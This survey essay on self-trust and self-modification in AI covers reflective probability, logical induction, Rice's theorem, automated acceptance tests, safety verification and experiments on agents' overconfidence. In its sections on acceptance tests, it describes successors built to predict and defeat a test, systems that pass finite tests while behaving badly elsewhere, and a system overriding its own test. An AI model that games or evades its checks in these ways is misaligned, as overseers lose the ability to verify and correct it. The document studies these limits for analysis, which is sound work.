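A system that assesses its own reasoning also has to describe its current probabilities in the same language it uses for everything else. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) points out that van Fraassen's principle becomes fully self-referential when the time between the current and later probabilities shrinks to zero.

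Self-reference of this kind can produce paradoxes. In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that no consistent language with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express "This sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a system can come very close to defining its own truth by using probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

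They considered a system that gives a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language that has a symbol for P itself. They proved that the probabilities can be coherent and also satisfy the following condition, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1**

A system that assigns a claim a probability of 70% is therefore certain that the probability it assigns is between 69% and 71%, and also that it is between 69.99% and 70.01%. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but it can't be zero.

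That small margin prevents the paradox. Let G be the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability of less than 80%". If the system gave G less than 80%, say 70%, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain that G was true, so it would have to give G 100%. If it gave G more than 80%, say 90%, it would be certain that G was false and would have to give it 0%. The only remaining possibility is exactly 80%. The system is then certain that its probability for G is extremely close to 80%, but not certain on which side it falls, so it can consistently give G 80%. Someone who can read the exact figure knows that G is false, because 80% is not less than 80%, but the system cannot reach that conclusion itself.

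Besides giving up exact self-knowledge, this approach has two other limits. First, the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, as the forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. The second limit resembles Löb's theorem. The condition above describes the system from outside, and we might also want the system to believe a general statement of it in its own language. Another post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, proves the impossibility stated in its title. The system can therefore be right about each of its probabilities, to any accuracy, and still be unable to endorse the general rule that it is right about them.

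### Logical induction

A usable theory of self-trust would also have to explain how a system with limited time arrives at its probabilities. Standard probability theory doesn't help much with mathematical claims, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. A real reasoner is unsure of the 87,653rd digit of π until it has done the calculation. But if the digit is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so the theory requires the reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

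*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one, stated in terms of a market. A reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a slow theorem prover in the background publishes its results. Each probability is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A trader is a program that reads the day's prices and places orders. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses do not, counting every outcome that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

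The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

This one condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it kept assigning a 30% probability to sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", although the late digits look random to any efficient program. A trader could sell shares in these sentences for 30 cents each and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. To avoid endless losses, the reasoner has to lower the price to about 10 cents.

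The reasoner can also become confident in theorems before the theorem prover proves them. If a simple program generates a list of theorems with extremely long proofs, their prices must approach $1 before the proofs arrive, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying them at low prices and waiting. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

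The 2016 paper proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Every day, the inductor simulates a collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, combines their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

### Trusting a logic from experience

A logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic (PA) learns to trust PA without proving it consistent. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that no PA proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction, where f is any fixed computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 100% as n increases. The proofs can be far too long for any computer to write out.

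The inductor does not become certain that PA is consistent for proofs of every length. Neither that claim nor its negation follows from PA, and the inductor's probability for any such sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor can also learn to trust theories stronger than its own. An inductor based on PA comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC up to any computable length, provided that ZFC is consistent. It also learns to reject inconsistent theories from any efficiently generated list, even when the shortest contradictions are very long. A method that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would trust ZFC too, but it would go on trusting inconsistent theories for a long time.

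If a logical inductor learns to expect no contradiction from a stronger logic, a system has some grounds for replacing its proof checker with one that uses that logic. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements. The inductor would learn to expect no contradiction even from Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Whether consistency is enough to trust a theory's proof depends on the claim. If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves that a program never deletes a file, then the program never does. If the program did delete one, the theory could prove that too, which would contradict the first proof. Consistency doesn't give the same guarantee when a theory proves that something will eventually happen, such as the button being pressed in the procrastination paradox.

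### A sentence that is true only below 80%

Logical inductors also learn what their own probabilities are. If a simple program can write out a list of questions, one for each day, such as "Do I give claim n more than 70% today?", the errors in the inductor's answers shrink towards zero, except when the probability lies almost exactly on the boundary.

A daily version of the sentence G is "On day n, I give this sentence less than 80%." The inductor has to compute its prices, so it cannot settle on an exact figure that no calculation reaches. If the price on day n is 60 cents, the sentence is true and each share is worth $1, so traders who have understood the pattern buy. If the price is 95 cents, the sentence is false and the shares are worthless, so they sell. Traders must change their orders gradually as the price changes, so they cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents.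 They stop trading at some price in between, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this price approaches 80 cents over time.

Each day the price lands a tiny distance above or below 80 cents, too close for an efficient trader to predict which. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to fall just below, which would make the sentence true. Traders would buy if that chance looked any higher and sell if it looked any lower. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to around 80%, so 80% is a fair probability even though the reasoner's own opinion determines whether each sentence is true.

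### Expecting today what one will think later

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a counterpart of van Fraassen's weighted average. Over time, a logical inductor's current probability for a claim comes to equal the probability it expects to give that claim on a chosen later day. The later belief reflects more time spent on the mathematics, rather than a test result as in the doctor's case.

This is not yet trust. Consider a reasoner that gives a claim 50% and expects to compute the right answer tomorrow, but also expects to react by believing the opposite. It still expects to give the claim 50% on average, and its later beliefs will be as wrong as possible. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to show why they needed a further theorem. Roughly stated, it is:

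**P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least p, in the long run**

A logical inductor may give φ a low probability now, but its probability for φ is at least 95% conditional on its later giving φ more than 95%. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving "if I prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ, and this result replaces that claim with one about high confidence.

The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold p, because complete deference to a later self would sometimes be a mistake. One example is the sentence "My later self will give this sentence less than 50%." A reasoner that knows its later self will give it 50% or more knows that the sentence is false, and should not defer. If it knows only that the later probability will be very close to 50%, it can't tell whether the sentence is true, and gives it about 50%.

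A logical inductor thus satisfies something close to the reflection principle without anyone requiring it to. Its self-trust follows from the fact that it cannot be exploited, which also makes its other beliefs accurate in the long run. This self-trust is therefore supported by more than the agreement between its present and later opinions.

### No date and no rewrite

These guarantees apply only in the long run, and nobody knows how long that is. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, the altered sequence still counts as a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days does not let a trader profit without limit. A logical inductor could therefore still be badly wrong about any particular question on any given date. A system deciding whether to adopt a rewrite needs to know whether its current belief about the rewrite is reliable,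 and these guarantees don't establish that.

The construction is also far too slow to use, and it has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

A more basic limit for self-improvement is that the later self in these theorems is the same algorithm after more days of computation. The same traders bet against it throughout and exploit any predictable difference between its current and later prices. A rewritten system would set its prices by some other procedure, so the theorems would not cover it.

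An inductor could still judge a rewritten successor by its record, as Hardy judged Ramanujan. If the successor produced a list of claims that were all theorems, the inductor would eventually learn to believe them before seeing proofs. This kind of trust requires claims that someone can eventually settle, and here too there is no known date by which the inductor will have learned it. The successor might also make a false claim after a thousand correct ones had earned the inductor's confidence.

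### A Bayesian expects to be well calibrated

A reasoner that follows ordinary probability theory has a much simpler argument for trusting itself, which is that it expects to be well calibrated. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) uses the reflection principle to explain why calibration matters. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives rain a probability of r, it rains with frequency r. This has the same form as van Fraassen's principle, with actual frequencies in place of the reasoner's own beliefs, and it would give other people a reason to defer to the forecaster.

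In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian is certain in advance of being well calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of outcomes and conditions on each outcome as it arrives. If rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, the forecaster's probability of rain each morning is also their best estimate of that day's outcome. The forecaster therefore expects the errors to average out over time. The same is true if someone checks only some of the days, as long as the rule for choosing them uses only earlier outcomes.

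Every coherent Bayesian has this certainty, including one that starts from absurd assumptions, so it is not evidence of good forecasting. Suppose it rains exactly on the days when the forecaster puts the chance of rain below 50%. The forecaster was sure that this would not happen, because it gave each day's outcome at most an even chance and therefore gave the first 30 days together a probability of less than one in a billion.

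Dawid thought his theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence. A forecaster with a terrible record can condition on all of it and remain certain of being well calibrated from now on. To treat the record as a sign of bad judgement, the forecaster has to question the original probabilities instead of reasoning from them, and the theory doesn't explain how to do that.

Logical inductors do better here. When an inductor learns the answers to mathematical questions soon enough, its actual average error on them, not just its own estimate of that error, shrinks to zero whatever the answers turn out to be. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this by reasoning about inductors from outside. But a system that relied on their proof to trust itself would also have to trust its own ability to follow the proof.

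### Can a faculty vouch for itself?

The philosopher William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity. In a 1986 paper, he considered how someone might argue that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to list many occasions on which perception was accurate. But to know that it was accurate, the person has to look, or rely on someone else who looked. Nobody could accept the argument's premises without already relying on perception in practice, even though its conclusion is not one of those premises, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument.

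An example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel shows how empty such support can be. A driver who has never tested her fuel gauge sees that it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes that the gauge is highly reliable. She would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. A language model that grades its own answers without an outside check is in a similar position, at least if it always marks them correct.

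Alston nevertheless thought that an epistemically circular argument could justify its conclusion. On his view, if perception is in fact reliable, a person can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that it is. Those beliefs can then serve as premises in an argument that perception is reliable. He recognised the weakness that any source of belief could be defended in the same way. A believer in crystal balls, for example, could use the ball to confirm its own past predictions. The argument justifies its conclusion only if the source is reliable, and it does not help the person find out whether it is.

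If we rejected all circular support, we could justify very little, because any test of perception uses perception somewhere and any defence of logic uses logic. Alston later argued that it is rational in practice to keep using well-established ways of forming beliefs, because every alternative has the same problem. Michael Bergmann separated harmless cases from harmful ones by asking whether the person already has doubts. Someone with no reason to distrust their memory may use it to learn that it is reliable, but if they seriously suspect that it is failing, they can't settle the matter by relying on it.

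Some self-checks are also better than others because they could have failed. A driver can't catch a faulty fuel gauge by consulting it again, but she might catch it by comparing the reading with how far she has driven since she last filled the tank. A system can similarly solve a problem by two different methods and compare the answers. This is still partly circular, because the system uses its own reasoning to compare them, but a disagreement would show that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if both methods share a flaw.

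Self-modification is a hard case under Bergmann's distinction. A system with no particular reason to doubt itself may be entitled to rely on its own judgement. But a rewrite that changes how the system judges evidence gives it a specific reason for doubt, and the rewritten system cannot remove that doubt with the judgement that changed. It needs evidence from something the rewrite did not change, such as a preserved copy of the old version, a proof checker or the result of an experiment.

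## Can any test decide whether a self-modification is an improvement?

A system that improves itself without people needs an automated acceptance test to turn the results from a preserved proof checker or a set of experiments into a decision. An ideal test would approve every real improvement and nothing else. No such test exists for programs in general, however much computing power it has, because no program can predict what every other program will do.

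### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is known as the halting problem. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do:

**No program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.**

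The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains the word "delete", but no checker can determine in every case whether a program will ever delete a file.

Suppose someone had a program that could always tell whether another program squares numbers. They could use it to find out whether any program A stops on a particular input. They would write a new program that first runs A on that input and then squares whatever number it receives. The new program squares numbers if A stops, but never reaches the squaring step if A runs forever. Checking whether the new program squares numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same method works for other properties of behaviour.

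"Scores higher than the current agent" is one of these properties, as long as the score depends on behaviour. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence. He concluded that any computable procedure for certifying a system's generality, including one the system runs on itself, will either certify some systems that aren't general or fail to certify some that are. He called self-improvement schemes that rely on such certificates "ill-posed". That may be true of a scheme that needs a perfect certificate of generality, but a system could improve itself for a long time knowing only that each successor is better at certain tasks.

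Real computers have finite memory, so exhaustive checking could in principle settle any question about them. This is rarely practical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still prove facts about particular programs, and a test can still be right about many programs.

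### Programs that use their own code

An acceptance test faces a further difficulty if the proposed successor can run the test on itself. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem shows that such successors exist. For any computable rule that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A programmer can therefore include the instruction "take a copy of this program's code and run the test on it", and some program will carry it out without having to look up its code anywhere.

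It might seem that a program containing a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. The following instruction shows how to avoid this:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Doing this to the quoted words reproduces the whole instruction. A program can likewise use one stored piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as data.

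### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses Kleene's theorem to show how to construct, for any acceptance test, a change that the test misjudges. In the paper's model, the current agent is a program p and the proposed successor is a program q. Each has a true score, which depends on its behaviour and may be impossible to compute. The acceptance test V is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects replacing p with q. V is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

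Their main example uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current agent p outputs 0, so its score is 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a successor q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, and then does the following:

**q outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q.**

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has rejected an improvement, so V is not complete. Every test that always finishes is therefore either unsound or incomplete. Moser and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

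The argument also works for any other score that depends only on behaviour, provided that one possible program scores higher than another. The successor then runs the higher-scoring program if V rejects the successor and the lower-scoring one if V accepts it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem shows only that no perfect test exists, but their proof constructs a change that defeats the test by predicting its decision. A real agent could do something similar without a copy of the test, by learning from past decisions or a reviewer's comments what the test tends to accept. Their theorem describes only the worst case, so it does not imply that real agents will do this.

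### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the test

A self-improving system may only need to find one improvement whenever its proposals include one, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues proved that no program can guarantee this either, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. Their proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a successor that runs the search itself, then outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of the current agent. The search therefore either selects a successor that is no better than the current agent or misses the only improvement on the list.

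Randomness may make a test harder to predict, but it cannot let the test settle any question that an ordinary test could not. Suppose a test flips coins and, for every proposal, has at least a two-thirds chance of giving the right answer. Because the test always finishes, only finitely many sequences of coin flips are possible for a given proposal. An ordinary program could try them all and give the majority answer. It would then be right every time, which is impossible.

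Hiding the test's code from the agent makes it harder to construct a proposal that defeats the test, but such a proposal still exists. A test that remembers earlier proposals has the same weakness, because for each state of its memory some proposal defeats it. Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't help either, since a single program can simulate them all.

The theorems do not apply to a test that uses a person's judgment, because the model covers only fully automated tests. This is not evidence that people judge changes more reliably, since a proposal that could predict a human reviewer's decision could exploit it in the same way.

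### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on programs that can run for any length of time. A simple search works if the measured score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and if the system considers a limited number of proposals and spends limited time generating each one. The search runs each candidate up to the step limit and returns the first whose measured score is higher than the current agent's. Moser and colleagues proved that this search never selects a candidate that fails to raise the measured score, and that it always finds a higher-scoring candidate if the proposals include one.

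The successor that is good if rejected no longer makes the search fail. To do the opposite of what the search decides, it would have to run the search inside itself, but the search runs candidates for the full time limit and so takes longer than any one candidate is allowed. The successor runs out of time and scores 0, and the search correctly rejects it.

Comparing scores exactly requires more assumptions when an agent acts in an environment. The version that Moser and colleagues proved assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, a limited number of steps, and a limit on the agent's computation at each step. It also assumes that event probabilities and rewards are exact fractions that a program can calculate. A simulated game could meet these conditions, but most real work does not.

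Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of changes that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. The version below has ten tasks. The true score counts every task the agent eventually solves, and the measured score counts only those it solves within the time limit. The first agent can solve all ten, but too slowly for the test.

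| Changes accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. The test measures the gain but not the loss, because it never ran long enough for the agent to solve the second task. None of these agents predicts or deceives the test.

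Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

### Will a safe system stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an acceptance test cannot even confirm that a change keeps a system safe, which might seem easier than confirming an improvement. In his model, an update rule turns each program into its successor, and the successor's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the program before it. "Safe" can mean any property of behaviour that a program lacks if it never answers.

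Gumbau Mezquita's theorem covers every update rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe and does not turn the program that never answers into a safe one. For such a rule, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

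That conclusion does not follow, because it is about a system already known to be safe, while the theorem is about arbitrary programs, which may not be safe to begin with. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update makes the program answer only the input 0. The updated program is never safe, so the question is easy to answer for a system known to be safe now, which will be unsafe after the update. The general problem is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program is safe before the update.

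A different update rule gives a direct counterexample. The definition of safety stays the same, but the successor now depends on the current program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the successor answers only the input 0. Otherwise, the successor adds 1 to every answer the current program would give. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns a program that answers 0 to everything into an unsafe one. But if the system starts by answering 1 to everything, its successors answer 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The system's behaviour never stops changing, and a short proof by induction shows that every successor is safe.

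For some other rules, future safety is undecidable even when the system is known to be safe now. For example, a rule might let the successor keep answering only if an unrelated program, specified by the current system, never halts. Whether future safety can be decided therefore depends on how the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita himself notes that limiting a system to a small set of permitted changes can take it outside the theorem, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve.

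He also argues that having one AI system supervise another does not help. A supervisor able to check a general system must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself and must represent everything the supervised system might do. A fixed proof checker does neither, yet it can verify a proof written by a far more capable system.

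Another of his results does apply to ordinary testing. Suppose a test examines finitely many cases after each change and accepts the system if it behaves correctly in all of them. A system that behaved well in exactly those cases and badly everywhere else would pass after every change without ever being safe, even if the set of cases kept growing. This elementary argument does not show that such a system is likely, but it does mean that a perfect test record cannot by itself rule one out.

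### A blind spot that trust reveals

Even a system that never makes a mistake has questions it cannot answer, and people who trust it can sometimes answer them easily. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved this for systems that may either answer a question or reply "don't know". They used three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
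- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

No system can be accurate and trusted and also have human-level reasoning. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and whose task is to decide whether programs halt. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that asks A about itself:

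**If A answers that this program halts, run forever. Otherwise, stop.**

If A answered that the program halts, the program would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so the program halts. The answer that the program runs forever would also be false, so A can only answer "don't know". But anyone who trusts A can use the same reasoning to prove that the program halts.

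This does not show that people reason better than machines. A could also prove the statement "if A is accurate, this program halts". People reach the answer only by assuming that A is accurate, so their proof is no more reliable than that assumption. A person could face a program that does the opposite of whatever that person predicts.

The result also holds for finite running times. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries A on whether the program will run past the limit, and stops immediately if A outputs "yes." A quick "yes" would be false, so an accurate A has to output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly as long as the limit. People who trust A have a proof that the program will run past the limit, and the proof is equally short for any limit.

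They also proved a version for systems that give probabilities. Here, A answers "halts" at random with probability p. It counts as calibrated if, whenever p is above zero, the program's actual chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of p. The new program asks A about itself many times to estimate whether p is above or below 50%, and its estimates are right at least 99% of the time. It runs forever if p seems to be above 50% and stops if p seems to be below 50%. If p were 60%, for example, the program would almost never halt, and if p were 40%, it would almost always halt. If p were exactly 50%, the program would usually keep asking forever. A is therefore calibrated only if it never answers "halts", even though the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

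This definition of calibration is much stricter than the ordinary one because the probability has to be nearly right for each program, not only on average. The theorem does not rule out a system that is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

### When the system trusts itself

Panigrahy and Sharan consider people who trust a system. Their proof also has a consequence for a system that trusts itself, although this is an inference they do not state. Suppose A assumes that it is accurate and reports every conclusion it can draw. It can follow the short proof that the program halts, so it reports this. The program then runs forever, so A's answer is false.

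An accurate system that assumes its own accuracy must therefore leave some consequences of that assumption undrawn or unreported. Löb's theorem places a similar limit on formal theories.

The same reasoning applies to acceptance tests. Suppose a system uses a sound test V and is given a successor that is good if V rejects it and bad if V accepts it. A sound test never accepts a bad successor, so V rejects this one, which makes it an improvement. If the system assumes V is sound, it can work this out, so it knows of an improvement that its own test rejects.

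The system could override V and adopt the successor anyway. This would do no harm, since the successor's behaviour depends only on V's decision. But the system's real acceptance test would then be V plus the override rule, and a new successor could defeat that combination. Panigrahy and Sharan similarly argue that when a system is trained to handle the program that defeated it, each new version has another program that it cannot handle.

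This may matter little in practice, because a system that turns down one contrived improvement can still adopt many others. The inference also applies only to a system that trusts itself completely. A system that believes its answers are nearly always right can treat the contrived program as a likely exception and still trust the rest.

### The cost of never accepting a bad change

The theorems don't rule out a sound test, meaning one that never accepts a bad change but sometimes rejects a good one. A test that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better option is to accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues showed that for their simple score, any sound test of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs in order, but no program can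 list all the true improvements. The result doesn't show whether anyone would want the missed improvements.

Most practical tests rely on statistical evidence instead, so they have to balance wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. Suppose a test rates each proposed change and accepts those above some threshold. The ratings of good and bad changes form two bell curves of the same width, and the average good change is one standard deviation above the average bad one. A threshold that accepts 5% of the bad changes then accepts 26% of the good ones. Accepting only 1% of the bad changes means accepting 9% of the good ones, and accepting only 0.1% of the bad means accepting less than 2% of the good. This tradeoff matters more when the system has to keep its total risk low over many rounds.

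Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proved a general form of this trade-off for safe and unsafe changes. When the evidence for the two kinds overlaps, a test that accepts almost no unsafe changes must also accept few safe ones. Neither better training nor combining several tests that use the same evidence can remove this limit. Scrivens reports a large overlap in three physical systems, where safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. At that distance, if the ratings follow bell curves, a test that accepts 1% of the unsafe changes would accept only about 1.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than choosing at random.

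Scrivens's alternative is to accept only small changes to a version already known to be safe. This requires knowing how far that version is from being unsafe, and how much its behaviour can shift for a given change in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together, these determine a distance within which every version must be safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, counting a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes within the distance were safe, but the test would also have rejected 92 safe changes among the 100 sampled beyond it. Scrivens also estimated the limit on how much behaviour could shift, using a safety factor, rather than proving it.

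Scrivens describes this as the advantage of verification over classification. But the distance test also classifies, since it accepts some parameter settings and rejects others. It escapes the trade-off because every change within the chosen distance is safe, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. The test guarantees only that a change is safe, not that it is an improvement.

### Changes designed for checking

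Designers can also make an exact check possible by restricting the changes a system may make. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) gives a small example in which a search program repairs logic circuits. Each circuit is a fixed tree of gates, and the only permitted change is to switch a gate between AND, OR and XOR. A circuit with eight inputs has seven gates, so there are 2,187 possible versions. The checker tests a proposed repair on all 256 combinations of input values, so it accepts every correct repair and no incorrect ones.

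When the checker rejected a repair, it could return an input on which the circuit failed. Using these inputs to rule out other candidates reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10. This made the search much faster but did not change which circuits the program could repair. Restricting the program's permissions, however, did limit the repairs available to it. When it could change only the four gates closest to the inputs, it could reach 81 versions of the circuit instead of 2,187, whatever search method it used.

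The exact check is practical only because the circuits are so small, since each additional input doubles the number of cases to try. Lu also separates the correctness of a repair from the choice of a better repair program. A higher benchmark score does not show that a successor will do better in use. Showing that requires a separate guarantee, based for example on fresh evaluations and an allowance for differences between the benchmark and real tasks.

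For larger systems, designers can check a simplified model instead. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software for running AI agents. An automated checker examines every case in a finite model of the software to confirm that no action can bypass the safety controls. The designers also tested the checker on deliberately broken models to show that it could detect faults, and they built the self-improvement loop so that it can only tighten its own restrictions. They compare records of the software's behaviour with the model, because the guarantee applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a limited guarantee, which requires only approximate trust in a successor over a fixed period.

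## How well do present AI systems know their own reliability?

No system can judge every change to itself correctly, but a system that is usually right could still improve itself for a long time. Only experiments can show how often present systems are right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Researchers now study the same question in agents that work alone on long tasks.

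### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of each model attempted the repairs, and another estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the software and the description of the fault. During the work it saw the first copy's progress, and afterwards it saw the finished repair. It could never run the tests, so it had to rely on its own judgement.

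| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident. Across all methods of asking, 62% of predictions about failed repairs gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of predictions about successful repairs gave a chance below 30%.

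The models were also poor at telling their successes from their failures. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly scores 1, the estimates made after the work scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. The estimates made before any work scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With so few successes to compare, these differences could be due to chance, but seeing the finished repair didn't help much.

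A finished repair may even mislead a reviewer by looking plausible. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating copy first gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting, which it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

Estimates of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It passed the true figure of 27% on the way down, but its discrimination by then was only 0.52. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the repairs that went on to succeed than on those that failed. Gemini was the exception, with discrimination rising from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work. If Claude had stopped whenever it began to doubt itself, it would have abandoned good and bad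 repairs at about the same rate.

### Why looking for bugs helped

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to find problems with the repair and then estimate its chance of success, instead of asking whether the repair was correct. The typical gap between stated and actual probabilities fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. The extra searching raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

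An ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a repair is right. In one task, a library catalogue was leaving out an identifier, and the repair added it to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the repair an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later step would still drop the identifier. It gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair failed.

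But looking for bugs can improve a model's calibration without helping it tell good repairs from bad ones. When most repairs fail, anything that makes an overconfident reviewer more pessimistic brings its average estimate closer to the actual success rate. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far each model's estimates fell on good and bad repairs. GPT's fell by 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on those that didn't, so the new instructions had only made it more pessimistic overall. A standard statistical correction, which uses known outcomes to adjust the stated probabilities, reduced GPT's calibration error to 1 point without any search for bugs.

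Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good repairs and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. These two models seem to have found real faults, though the difference between good and bad repairs was not statistically significant for either model. Only a larger drop for bad changes helps a system choose among changes to itself, because lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

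Asking several models does not easily solve the problem either. Before the work, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model that reviews its own work might be overconfident because it prefers its own style, and earlier experiments give some reason to expect this. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can often recognise their own writing, and that the better a model is at this, the more it favours that writing (cited in Zhang and colleagues' review). Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models can prefer their own answer even when it is objectively worse.

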